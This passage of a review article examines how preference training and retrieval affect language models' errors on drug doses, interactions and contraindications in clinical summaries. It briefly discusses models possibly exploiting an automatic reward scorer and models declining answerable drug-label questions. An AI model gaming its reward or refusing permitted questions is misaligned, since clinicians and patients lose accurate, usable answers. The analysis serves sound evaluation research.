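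Most lines in the two versions were identical, so the team also tried giving those lines less weight. In place of an answer's ordinary log-probability, they used

$$f(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th line of the report. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for a line that GPT-4 marked as referring to an earlier exam, or for its rewritten version, and $\gamma$ for any other line. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives standard DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the unmarked lines. The same weighting could help with doses, since a wrong dose may be only a few words in a long summary.

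The team tested each version on 1,383 studies, using a list of words such as "unchanged" and "previous" to find references to earlier exams. Radiology experts also checked 33 studies by hand.

| Version | Lines citing a prior exam, per report (word search) | Reduction factor | Lines citing a prior exam, per report (experts) | Reports with a major error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.34 | – | 0.97 | 64 |
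| SFT on edited reports | 1.28 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 61 |
| DPO, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.42 | 3.2 | 0.52 | 64 |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.28 | 4.8 | 0.30 | 85 |
| DPO, $\gamma = 0$ | 0.39 | 3.4 | 0.39 | 70 |

All three versions of DPO clearly reduced invented exams, although the experts' counts imply smaller reductions, by factors of 1.9 to 3.2. The version with the fewest invented exams also had the most reports with a major error, 28 of 33 compared with 21 for the original model. That difference could be partly due to chance, but this version also scored significantly lower than the original model on RadGraph-F1, an automatic measure of clinical accuracy. Standard DPO reduced invented exams less, with no apparent increase in major errors.

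Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't stop the model from citing earlier exams, because SFT on the edited reports made almost no difference. But the model may have been imitating its examples. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references, so the edited reports still contained an average of 1.17 lines that seemed to cite an earlier exam, and after SFT the model wrote 1.28 such lines per report. SFT might have worked much better on fully cleaned reports, as it did for Hegselmann's team. The experiment does show that DPO has an advantage when the cleaning is imperfect, because a chosen report that still contains one reference to an earlier exam is useful as long as the rejected report contains more.

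### Pairs that mostly teach completeness

Other researchers have taken a good summary and made a worse version to use as the rejected example in DPO. In *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to turn doctors' discharge summaries into "hallucinated" versions by adding unimportant details from the patient's notes or omitting essential ones from the summary.

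Most of the resulting errors were omissions or unimportant details that the notes supported, so they were not hallucinations by the definitions used here. The medical students who checked the edits also counted harmful omissions as hallucinations. The paper's breakdowns differ slightly, but added text accounts for at most 14% of the hallucinations in any of them. Training on these pairs should therefore mainly teach a model to include important information.

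DPO on 5,000 notes produced modest gains over SFT. Llama 2 7B rose from 6.35 to 6.65 on a factuality scale scored by GPT-4, and the older GPT-2 rose from 5.09 to 5.49. Human annotators also ranked both DPO models above their SFT counterparts, but the gap was small for Llama 2, whose average rank improved from 2.24 to 2.09, where 1 is best.

*SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a larger follow-up, compared DPO with a method called SALT. SALT aligns the chosen and rejected summaries word by word. It raises the probability of words that appear in both summaries or only in the chosen one, and lowers the probability of words that appear only in the rejected one. In principle, this suits small edits such as a changed dose, because SALT penalizes the wrong number and not the text around it.

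Two medical students compared 50 summaries from each trained model with summaries from the matching SFT model and had to pick a winner each time. The table gives the results for pairs in which GPT-4 had made a good summary worse.

| Model and method | Wins against SFT (%) | Factuality score from GPT-4 (SFT → trained) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DPO | 78 | 3.96 → 4.42 |
| GPT-2, SALT | 72 | 3.96 → 4.60 |
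| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 60 | 6.48 → 6.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, SALT | 74 | 6.48 → 6.82 |

The 60% result for DPO on Llama 2 is weak. If that means 30 wins in 50 comparisons, chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about a fifth of the time. SALT's 74% is much more convincing. But the students looked for missing as well as incorrect information, so a model could win by being more complete. Nobody counted hallucinations, so neither study shows that its method reduced unsupported statements.

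*SYNFAC-EDIT* also tested the reverse approach, in which GPT models corrected drafts written by a small model. Training on these pairs improved GPT-2, but Llama 2 performed much worse than its SFT version. The researchers suggest that the weak drafts contained mistakes too simple for Llama 2 to learn from. The corrections were also unreliable. In a check of ten examples, a doctor and two medical students preferred GPT-4's corrected version only 27% of the time. In the detector-guided study, each model revised its own drafts, so the rejected answers contained the model's own mistakes.

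Training against omissions can be useful in its own right. Radiologists sometimes leave an enlarged heart out of a report if the X-ray was ordered to check the position of a tube or other device, and models trained on those reports learn to leave out findings too. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) trained models on pairs of reports in which one mentioned a particular finding and the other omitted it. This helped the models detect more findings.

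### Scoring notes claim by claim

GRPO can reward completeness and accuracy together. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, October 2025) used it to train Llama-3.1-8B to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. They set aside a fifth of their 1,000 conversations for testing.

The model wrote three notes for each conversation. GPT-4o split the conversation and each note into claims, and an evaluation method called DocLens calculated two scores. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, and recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note includes. The reward combined them:

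$$\text{reward} = 10 \times \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Both scores improved, including on ACI-Bench, a separate set of conversations that the team had not used in training.

| Test set | Precision, before → after (%) | Recall, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations from the training collection | 84.4 → 89.9 | 64.6 → 69.2 |
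| ACI-Bench | 88.6 → 90.8 | 65.2 → 69.7 |

Unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 15.6% to 10.1% of all claims on the first set and from 11.4% to 9.2% on the second. When the team also set the reward to zero for notes that scored below 6 out of 10, training took two passes through the data instead of three, with almost the same results.

DocLens supplied both the reward and the final scores, so the model may have learned to exploit DocLens's mistakes. As an outside check, Jhaveri and colleagues had GPT-5 compare notes from before and after training. GPT-5 chose the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, but chose the two versions about equally often for factuality. The abstract reports a preference on factuality too, which the results section doesn't support. GPT-5 did count fewer hallucinations in the trained model's notes, but this check was still automated,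 and the team reported no check by clinicians.

The reward also gives every claim equal weight. Suppose a conversation contains 25 claims and a note covers 17 of them. If 18 of the note's 20 claims are supported, its reward is about 7.7. Correcting a wrong dose would make one more of the note's claims supported and cover one more claim from the conversation, raising the reward to about 8.2. Leaving the dose wrong and adding two minor details from the conversation would raise it to about 8.3. GRPO would then reinforce the note with the wrong dose more strongly than the corrected one.

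A reward that penalises contradictions specifically might do better. *G-CARL* (2026) trains models to explain medical reports to patients, using a checker that compares each medical claim with retrieved evidence to find conflicts. This avoids penalising sensible general advice just because the retrieved text doesn't mention it. To check a dose in a summary, the checker would also need to compare it with the patient's own record, since a normal dose of the right drug can still be wrong for that patient.

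### Better ratings, with invented numbers

A model can be rated much more accurate and still invent numbers. In *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (October 2025), Fan, Sun and colleagues used DPO to train Mistral-7B to rewrite informal nursing notes about heart failure patients in intensive care. In their 21,210 preference pairs, expert-verified rewrites by a GPT model ranked highest and the original notes ranked lowest.

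Clinical experts rated a random sample of 100 notes from each version. On a 100-point scale, accuracy rose from 65.2 to 79.6, completeness from 62.8 to 77.3, and readability from 76.1 to 87.2. The GPT rewrites scored 94.1 for accuracy, 14.5 points higher than the trained model.

Fan and colleagues report that DPO largely eliminated fabricated content, but they give examples instead of a count. Accuracy ratings can't substitute for a count, because a model could score higher by restoring missing values or correcting terminology while fabricating just as often.

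The paper's example of a DPO-trained rewrite contains fabrications. The original note records that staff lowered a ventilator's oxygen level to 50% but doesn't give the earlier level. The trained model wrote that it had gone from 60% to 50%. It also made up starting values for two other settings and confused one type of pressure with another. The model without DPO training also confused the pressures, but it didn't make up any starting values.

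The preference pairs may have contributed to this. When the rejected answer is the original note, by definition all its facts are supported, so the pair rewards clearer writing and can't penalise an unsupported statement. A model trained this way on medication records could turn "metoprolol 25 mg" into "metoprolol reduced from 50 mg to 25 mg". The current dose would be correct, but the summary would report a dose change that never happened.

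## Has training been tested on doses, interactions and contraindications directly?

Several research teams tested this directly in 2026, mostly on small open models. Training usually helped, but SFT often improved the models more than DPO or GRPO did, and those later stages made some models worse. No published study appears to have counted the wrong doses in a model's written answers before and after preference training.

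The experiments measured three different abilities: flagging a hazard, choosing a safer drug, and stating a true drug fact. For example, if a doctor proposes ibuprofen for pain relief in a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin, a model could mark the prescription as unsafe, suggest paracetamol instead, or explain that ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in people on warfarin. RxSafeBench tests the second ability, choosing a safer drug.

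Improving one of these abilities doesn't necessarily improve the others. A model may flag the ibuprofen only because it flags nearly everything, or suggest paracetamol only because it always does. It may also be able to describe the interaction and still recommend ibuprofen, just as GPT-4o-mini could state the single-dose limit for paracetamol without applying it.

### Flagging unsafe prescriptions

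In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained 12 open models to judge whether a prescription was safe for a particular patient. They had Claude write 5,001 fictional cases about 87 common medicines, using information from Drugs.com and the DrugBank database. Each case combined a prescription with a patient profile that included allergies, kidney function and other medicines. The model had to call the prescription safe or unsafe and identify which of 17 kinds of risk applied. About half of the safe cases contained something that looked risky but wasn't.

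The team tested the models on 729 cases about 11 medicines that did not appear in the training cases. The models had no drug labels to consult.

Every model first went through SFT on explanations written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Khosravi and colleagues then continued from that version in two separate ways:

- **Written checks.** The model had more SFT, on examples that set out the evidence for each risk before saying whether the risk applied.
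- **GRPO.** A program scored the model's eight answers to each case against the correct verdict and list of risks. Missing an unsafe prescription carried the largest penalty.

The table gives results for seven of the models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of unsafe prescriptions the model flagged, and the second is the percentage of safe prescriptions it flagged by mistake. The last three models are guardrails, built to screen text for harmful content.

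| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then written checks | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2 / 10.0 | 98.4 / 24.6 | 97.1 / 17.1 | 95.5 / 12.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.2 / 15.0 | 96.6 / 13.4 | 96.0 / 7.2 | 97.6 / 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2 / 64.5 | 96.3 / 20.3 | 96.3 / 13.1 | 98.7 / 27.5 |
| MedGemma-4B | 92.3 / 38.6 | 97.9 / 26.0 | 97.4 / 17.4 | 98.2 / 16.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 86.5 / 28.0 | 96.3 / 16.9 | 96.6 / 10.9 | 98.4 / 28.3 |
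| ShieldGemma-2B | 89.1 / 56.4 | 95.3 / 15.4 | 96.6 / 16.9 | 98.4 / 40.1 |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.5 / 0.0 | 87.1 / 3.7 | 95.8 / 14.6 | 98.8 / 12.8 |

SFT produced most of the improvement. GRPO then helped 10 of the 12 models catch more unsafe prescriptions, but increased false alarms in seven. After GRPO, ShieldGemma-2B flagged 40.1% of safe prescriptions. The scoring rule probably encouraged false alarms, because it penalised them less heavily than missed hazards.

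GRPO had the opposite effect on Qwen3-4B, cutting its false alarms from 86 to 45 but raising its missed hazards from 6 to 17. These counts are calculated from the percentages, which imply that the test contained 379 unsafe and 350 safe prescriptions. Accuracy rose from 87.4% to 91.5%, but accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. For a hospital that considered a missed hazard four times as harmful as a false alarm, the GRPO version would be slightly worse.

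The written checks reduced false alarms in nine of the 12 models and led to higher accuracy than GRPO in eight. An extra round of ordinary SFT barely changed false alarms, so longer training doesn't explain the benefit.

False alarms would matter more in practice than in this test, where over half of the prescriptions were unsafe. If only 50 in 1,000 were unsafe, Qwen3-14B after GRPO would flag about 49 of them along with 114 safe prescriptions, so 70% of its alerts would be wrong. With written checks, it would flag 48 unsafe prescriptions and 68 safe ones. Doctors tend to ignore systems that raise too many alarms. *MARD* (Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that doctors override about 90% of drug interaction alerts.

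GRPO improved detection of allergies and adverse reactions, raising Qwen3-8B's F1 from 43.7 to 68.7 out of 100, but written checks worked better for dosage and toxicity. Khosravi and colleagues suggest that GRPO helped less with these because its reward didn't cover numerical reasoning. A model could earn the full reward for flagging a dosage problem without working out the correct dose, so these results don't measure how often the models would state a wrong dose themselves.

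Claude's cases may also be tidier than real ones. Five medical students checked 507 of them and largely agreed with the labels, but when the team tested the models on real patient data, only 27–41% of the risk categories the models flagged were correct. The labels for those patients came from simple rules and contained errors, so the true figure could be higher.

### Detecting interactions in simulated patients

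*Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (Abdullah, Cambria and Živković, 2026) compared several ways of training Mistral-7B. It measured how well each version identified dangerous drug combinations in 500 fictional scenarios. For some versions, physicians also marked 100 answers for hallucinations, defined narrowly as physiologically impossible statements.

The baselines included DPO and ORPO, a related method that adds a preference term to the SFT loss. Both used 5,000 human preferences. The team's own method replaced the human labels with automatic scores. The model wrote eight answers to each scenario, and a scoring program compared the drugs and conditions in them with a large network of biomedical facts. The program lowered an answer's score if its drugs interacted or if the answer conflicted with normal limits for the body. The team built preference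 pairs from the scores and trained the model on them with ORPO. They did this for five rounds, with new answers each time.

| Version of Mistral-7B | Interaction detection (F1, out of 100) | Answers with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general medical data | 62.1 | 23.7 |
| DPO on human preferences | 71.3 | – |
| ORPO on human preferences | 72.8 | 14.1 |
| SFT on safety scenarios | 74.9 | 11.4 |
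| SFT plus a DrugBank rule check | 80.4 | 9.8 |
| ORPO on automatic scores, one round | 81.5 | – |
| ORPO on automatic scores, five rounds | 91.6 | 5.1 |

The results don't include Mistral-7B before any of this training. Among the trained versions, SFT on scenarios like those in the test worked slightly better than either method based on human preferences, so relevant examples may have mattered more than the training method.

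The automatic method appears to have used the same 1,750 training scenarios, since its five rounds produced 70,000 answers, exactly eight per scenario in each round. The fairest comparison is therefore with SFT on safety scenarios, and the gain on interactions is still large, from 74.9 to 91.6. The fall in hallucinations from 11.4% to 5.1% could be due to chance, since physicians marked only 100 answers per version.

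Abdullah and colleagues ran a separate rule-based safety check, which also favoured their method. They describe it as independent of the scoring program, but both rely on DrugBank. If DrugBank lacks an interaction, the training and the check could both miss it. The paper also groups small dosing errors with other minor deviations, so it's unclear whether the method reduced wrong doses.

### Prescribing without forbidden combinations

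Traditional Chinese medicine offers an unusually clear test of DPO on contraindications because it has fixed lists of herbs that practitioners must not combine, such as licorice and gan sui. In *Syndrome, Synergy, and Safety*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) used a program that checks prescriptions for these combinations and for highly toxic herbs.

In each of the 37,098 preference pairs, the chosen answer was a prescription that had passed both the program and a human review, and the rejected answer was the same prescription with a forbidden herb added. DPO came last, after three rounds of SFT. The first round taught models to write prescriptions, the second to explain their reasoning and end with a safety check, and the third to adjust prescriptions at follow-up visits.

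The team then gave 10 models 53 prompts designed to provoke unsafe prescriptions. The table shows the violation rate after each stage for six of the models. The paper doesn't report their rates before the first stage.

| Model | First SFT | SFT with reasoning | SFT on follow-up visits | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 7.9 | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.2 | 41.9 | 33.8 | 27.1 |
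| Gemma-2-9B | 34.0 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 18.9 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 38.2 | 40.1 | 41.0 | 38.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 41.2 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 33.8 |
| Mistral-24B | 34.0 | 25.7 | 23.2 | 21.1 |

DPO lowered the violation rate in nine of the 10 models and raised it in Gemma-2-9B. The average drop was 3.7 percentage points, or about two prompts. The result for any single model is weak evidence, because changes of this size could be chance, including LLaMA-3.1-8B's drop from about six violations to two and Gemma-2-9B's rise from seven to 10. Drops in nine of 10 models would be less likely than either of those changes if DPO had no effect.

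Part of the drop in violations after DPO only reversed an earlier rise. The third round of SFT had raised the violation rate in eight of the 10 models, perhaps because training on follow-up visits weakened what they had learned about safety checks. The final rate was on average only two points lower than after the second round. The experiment also lacks a version with more SFT in place of DPO, so extra training could account for some of the drop.

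Chen and colleagues suspect that the pairs were too narrow. Adding gan sui to an otherwise valid prescription creates an obvious error, and a model can learn to avoid gan sui without learning which herbs it conflicts with. Even after DPO, Mistral-7B violated the rules on more than a quarter of the prompts. The researchers conclude that checking finished prescriptions with a program is simpler and more reliable for fixed rules like these. Another option is constrained decoding, which blocks forbidden output as the model writes.

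Both alternatives are harder to apply when the right choice depends on the patient. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RES-MR*, trained a model to choose a set of medicines for a hospital visit, using the patient's history and facts retrieved from a medical database. They used SFT, then reinforcement learning with a reward that balanced expected benefit against a risk limit for each patient. A frail older person with several illnesses would have a lower limit than a healthy young adult.

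The paper reports better accuracy and safety than earlier systems. However, GPT-5 wrote the explanations used for supervised fine-tuning after seeing which medicines each patient had received. Those explanations may have taught the model to justify a prescription convincingly, whether or not it was the best choice.

### Explaining how two drugs interact

A model can correctly warn that two drugs interact but explain the interaction wrongly. The antifungal voriconazole slows the breakdown of the cancer drug axitinib, which raises the amount of axitinib in the body. A model that reversed the drugs' roles would still be right that they interact, but a doctor who believed it might adjust the dose of the wrong drug.

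Riyazat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to identify the mechanisms of drug interactions. For each pair of drugs, the model received facts from DrugBank about the enzymes and proteins involved, together with five similar pairs whose interactions were known. It had to choose one of seven mechanism families and one of 147 subtypes, and indicate which drug affected the other.

The team first trained the model with SFT on explanations written by three larger models, then with DPO. In many of the DPO pairs, the chosen and rejected answers contained the same explanation and differed only in the final prediction. A rejected answer might reverse the direction of the interaction, for example. Using the same explanation in both answers kept the model from learning to prefer a particular length or style. A program generated the errors, so the team didn't need people to label the pairs.

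On the validation set, DPO raised macro-F1 from 0.651 to 0.797. Macro-F1 averages F1 across the seven families, so rare mechanisms count as much as common ones. The trained model scored only 0.554 on a separate test set, and 0.463 when the test drugs were absent from the training data. The validation examples had gone through the same filtering as the training data, which may have made them easier. The main test results don't include the model before DPO, so the size of the gain on unfiltered examples is unknown.

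The model also depended heavily on the similar pairs it received. Without them, macro-F1 fell from 0.533 to 0.178, not far above random guessing. Part of that fall may have come from the unfamiliar format, since the model had always had such examples in training. Even so, the experiment mainly shows that training can help a model use evidence about interactions, and it gives little reason to expect better closed-book answers.

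The paper reports a hallucination rate of less than 0.04%, but this counts only citations of evidence the model had not been given. Under the broader definition used here, every wrong mechanism is also a hallucination. A model could cite a real enzyme, name the wrong mechanism and still make no citation errors. The model's explanation also disagreed with its final answer in 34–56% of pairs, depending on the test set.

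### Calculating a dose

*Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (Ming, Zhang and Wu, 2026) came closest to counting wrong doses before and after preference training. It used MedCalc-Bench, a set of questions that require calculating dosages and other values from patient notes. Ming, Zhang and Wu trained models to write a short program containing the formula and the patient's values. A computer then ran the program, so the model didn't have to do the arithmetic.

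After SFT, the team had each model write more programs and kept the ones that crashed or gave wrong answers. They paired each failure with a correct program for the same question, producing about 1,500 preference pairs. The table gives average accuracy across all types of calculation.

| Training | LLaMA3-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt with one worked example) | 27.1 | 16.1 |
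| SFT on answers | 33.4 | 37.3 |
| SFT on programs | 54.4 | 57.9 |
| SFT on programs, then weighted DPO | 55.3 | 59.7 |

Most of the improvement came from teaching the models to write programs. Preference training added only 0.95 points overall for LLaMA3-8B and 1.81 for Mistral-7B. It raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on dosage questions by 22.5 points, but accuracy in several other categories stayed the same or fell.

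That dosage result is promising but uncertain. The category may be very small, since nine more correct answers out of 40 would produce a gain of exactly 22.5 points. The paper highlights no similar gain for Mistral-7B.

The method also combined DPO with further SFT, so DPO can't take all the credit. Ming and colleagues gave each preference pair a weight:

$$w = 1 - \frac{|p_w - p_l|}{p_w + p_l}$$

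Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the model's probabilities for the correct and incorrect programs. The DPO loss counts in proportion to $w$, and an SFT loss on the correct program counts in proportion to $1-w$. If the two programs are equally likely, $w$ is 1 and only the DPO loss counts. If one is 20 times as likely as the other, $w$ is about 0.1 and the SFT loss dominates.

The formula gives the same weight whichever program is more likely. When the model gives a much higher probability to a program with the wrong conversion factor, training therefore consists mostly of imitating the correct program. Standard DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to pairs on which the model has moved furthest in the wrong direction.

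The experiment tested whether models could calculate a dose from a patient's notes, which is a different skill from recalling a medicine's usual dose or copying one accurately into a summary. Running a program also can't correct a value the model has misread. In one of the paper's printed examples, the notes describe a 73-year-old Caucasian man, but the program that estimates his kidney function uses an age of 49 and a multiplier for Black patients. The printed result doesn't match the program either, so this could be an editing mistake. If a model made the same error in a clinic, the estimate would be wrong even though the arithmetic was correct, and any dose based on it might be wrong too.

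## How much do drug labels and database checks help without further training?

Giving a model the right passage from a drug label can improve its answers far more than preference training usually has. In *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on questions about US drug labels. Average accuracy on factual questions rose from 22% without the label to 79% with the right passage. In Savage and colleagues' test on exam questions, DPO added only seven or eight points to SFT. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but they suggest that preference training would need much larger gains to match retrieval. The weak point of retrieval is finding the right passage. When the models had the whole label instead, their accuracy was only 53%.

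### From a question to a cited answer

Retrieval means searching reference documents for relevant passages and adding them to the model's prompt. The model itself doesn't change, so a hospital can keep the system up to date by replacing old labels with new ones.

1. It identifies the product that the question is about.
2. It searches that product's label for the relevant section.
3. It adds a passage from that section to the prompt.
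4. The model answers and cites the passage.

Any of these steps can produce a wrong dose. In the dosing rules that Kousar and colleagues compiled, Regular Strength Tylenol contains 325 mg of paracetamol per tablet, with a labeled limit of 10 tablets in 24 hours. Extra Strength contains 500 mg per caplet, with a labeled limit of six. If the system retrieved the Regular Strength label for someone taking Extra Strength caplets, the model could repeat the 10-tablet limit accurately and the person could take 5,000 mg in a day.

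The search can also pick the wrong section or too few sections. Rayeed and colleagues found that the "Contraindications" section omits most of the risky conditions that appear elsewhere in the label. Dosing information can also be split, with the usual dose in one section and the reduction for patients with kidney disease in another.

Developers can lose information when they divide a label into passages. Xiong and colleagues removed any table they couldn't reliably convert to plain text. If a hospital's system removed a table of doses by kidney function, the model would receive the standard dose with no sign that a lower one existed.

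A model can cite the right passage and still give the wrong dose. The label for Wakix, a narcolepsy drug, lists an adult starting dose of 8.9 mg once a day, increasing to at most 17.8 mg after seven days. A model could cite this label correctly but give 17.8 mg as the starting dose, which is twice the correct amount.

### FDARxBench: 17,223 questions on 700 labels

Researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created FDARxBench. FDA staff compare generic drug labels with the original drugs' labels, and three of them helped define which questions were relevant to that work. GPT-4o-mini then wrote questions and reference answers from passages in 700 prescription drug labels, and automatic filters removed the faulty ones.

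Of the final 17,223 questions, 9,888 are factual questions about a single section, 3,400 are multi-hop questions that require information from two sections, and 3,935 have no answer in the label. The ten models, all older than the leading models of late 2026, ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives their average accuracy on the answerable questions.

| What the model received | Factual questions (%) | Multi-hop questions (%) |
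|---|---|---|
| Question only (closed-book) | 22 | 34 |
| Whole label | 53 | 40 |
| Only the passages used to write the question | 79 | 74 |

The whole label always contained the right passages, so the extra text must have made the questions harder. The average label was about 7,700 tokens (word fragments) long. Accuracy on factual questions fell as labels got longer (correlation −0.57) and as the number of tables rose (−0.35). On multi-hop questions, GPT-5.1 did worse with the whole label (46.1%) than with no label (51.5%), perhaps because it declined to answer 30.8% of them when it had the label.

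Grading may explain part of the accuracy gap between giving a model the whole label and giving it only the right passages. Each reference answer covers only the passages that GPT-4o-mini was given, so a fuller answer that used other parts of the label could be marked wrong. In a check of 19 factual answers, the judge model rejected every wrong answer but also four of the 12 that people considered correct. True accuracy was therefore probably higher than the table shows.

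The multi-hop scores are less reliable than the factual ones. One question asks for the peak blood level of dextroamphetamine "compared to the available strength of the oral solution", which is not a meaningful comparison. GPT-4o-mini also had the highest multi-hop score when given the right passages, ahead of GPT-5.2, probably because it had written the questions and answers.

Models given the whole label also had to cite the passages that supported their answers. The best F1 scores for these citations were 0.53 on factual questions and 0.46 on multi-hop questions. Labels often repeat the same fact in several places, but only the original passage counted, so some citations scored as errors may have been valid.

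In practice, a system would usually search for a few passages instead of giving the model the whole label. The study's best search method matched passages by both keywords and meaning. Its top five results contained 76% of the passages needed for factual questions, and its top ten contained 81%. If a model answered 79% of questions correctly when it had the right passage, a system using the top five results would get about 60% right, plus a few points for answers from memory when the search missed the passage. Xiong and colleagues didn't test such a system from start to finish.

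### Declining to answer when the label is silent

The team made unanswerable questions by inserting a medical term that wasn't in the label into question templates. One example is how doctors should monitor BNP, a hormone measured to detect heart failure, in patients taking a product called New Day. The correct response is to say that the label doesn't cover this.

| Model, given the whole label | Factual questions declined (%) | Multi-hop questions declined (%) | Unanswerable questions answered (%) |
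|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3 | 17.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.9 | 20.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1 | 17.4 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.7 | 30.8 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7 | 36.6 | 1.3 |
| Average of all ten | 17.4 | 28.2 | 3.4 |

Most of the models rarely invented an answer, but they often declined questions that were answerable from the label. GPT-5.2 did this the most, declining more than a third of the multi-hop questions. Claude Opus 4.6 instead answered almost a quarter of the unanswerable questions. The F1 score for refusals ranged from 0.70 for GPT-5.2 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model.

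Which behaviour is better depends on how often the label lacks the answer. Suppose staff ask 1,000 factual questions and the label contains the answers to 900 of them. At these rates, GPT-5.2 would decline about 186 of the 900 and invent an answer to one of the other 100. Claude Opus 4.6 would decline 100 of the 900 and invent answers to 23 of the other 100. A pharmacist who can look up the answers to declined questions would probably prefer GPT-5.2, but a patient who gets no answer may guess.

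Real gaps in a label are often harder to recognise than those in this test. A simple word search could identify every unanswerable question in the test, because the inserted term is missing from the label. A search would not help if a label discussed side effects in children but gave no dose for them, and a model might then try to work one out from the adult dose. Supplying documents can make this kind of error more likely, as the drug facts did for most of the models that Kousar and colleagues tested. Some researchers therefore train models to abstain.

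### RxQA with and without the reference books

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* measured how much drug references help doctors as well as a model. Google's AMIE system and a group of primary care physicians answered the 600 RxQA questions from memory, then again with references. The physicians received the relevant drug label, while AMIE had to search US and British drug references for it.

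| | Easier questions, without → with references (%) | Harder questions, without → with references (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 52.8 → 73.8 | 50.6 → 57.9 |
| Physicians | 46.5 → 67.4 | 41.5 → 47.8 |

The references added 21 points to AMIE's accuracy on the easier questions but only 7 on the harder ones. The questions were chosen based on the closed-book failures of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model AMIE runs on, and this explains part of AMIE's gain. But the physicians gained almost as much, and the questions weren't chosen based on their failures, so the benefit is probably real.

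The physicians' scores on the harder questions also show that better search alone isn't always enough. They had the correct label in front of them and still got more than half of those questions wrong. Some of the questions may have been flawed, because the harder group included everything rated from "medium" to "impossible".

### When a search finds nothing

Retrieval can replace one kind of error with a more dangerous one. In *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*, Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4o mini to a Korean government database of drugs that doctors should not prescribe during pregnancy, to young children or together with certain other drugs. They tested it on 100 questions of each type, half of which involved a real contraindication.

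| Type of question | Accuracy without retrieval (%) | Accuracy with retrieval (%) | Contraindications missed with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 52 | 94 | 5 of 50 |
| Young children | 50 | 92 | 6 of 50 |
| Two drugs together | 51 | 79 | 21 of 50 |

(The abstract gives different accuracies, including 89% for drug pairs, but the detailed counts support the figures here.)

Without retrieval, GPT-4o mini seems to have called nearly everything contraindicated. For drug pairs, it had an accuracy of 51% and an F1 of 0.67, which is possible only if it flagged at least 49 of the 50 dangerous pairs and almost all of the safe ones. Retrieval greatly improved overall accuracy and left at most two false alarms, but the system called 21 dangerous pairs safe, compared with at most one without retrieval.

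The database listed only contraindications, so when the search found nothing, the model treated the drugs as safe. The 50 dangerous pairs came from that database, but the system missed 21 of them because it searched for text that resembled the question, and a question about two drugs can match many entries that mention only one. An ordinary program that looked up both drugs by active ingredient should have found nearly all of them.

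### Checks outside the model

A program can also check a model's finished answer. An interaction check looks up each pair of drugs in a database, and a dose-range rule compares each dose with a minimum and maximum. A single-dose limit of 1,000 mg would have blocked GPT-4o-mini's advice to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once. But another program first has to extract the drugs and doses from the text, and extraction mistakes can make either check useless or harmful.

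*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (Jayaraman, 2026) describes a check that introduced dosing errors. A small model on a phone listed the medicines in photographs of prescriptions, and a set of rules then removed any that the text didn't seem to support. These rules cut the number of false medicines from 45 to 1 without removing any correct ones. But another rule replaced the model's frequency and duration with the values it found within 50 characters of the drug's name. Those values sometimes belonged to the medicine on the next line, so the rule introduced seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named medicines. A later version took values only from the same line. The test used just 15 made-up prescriptions, but crowded medication lists are also common in real records.

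Another approach is to apply the rules while choosing the answer. In *From Scores to Safe Sets*, Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues (October 2026) used scores from an existing language model that rated how well each of 151 drugs suited a hospital patient. A separate program then chose the list of drugs with the highest total score that stayed within a limit on interactions:

$$\max_{x}\ \sum_i s_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = K \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{(i,j)\in E} x_i x_j \le B$$

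Here $s_i$ is the score of drug $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the list includes that drug and 0 if it doesn't. $K$ is the number of drugs on the list, $E$ is the set of 1,425 pairs that the interaction database flags, and $B$ is the number of flagged pairs allowed.

Considering the whole drug list at once can produce a better result than repairing it one pair at a time. Suppose a patient needs two drugs that don't interact. Drug A scores 10, B and C score 9 each, and D scores 1. A interacts with both B and C. A simple repair method starts with A and B, removes B because it scores lower, and can then add only D, for a total of 11. The best choice is B and C, which total 18.

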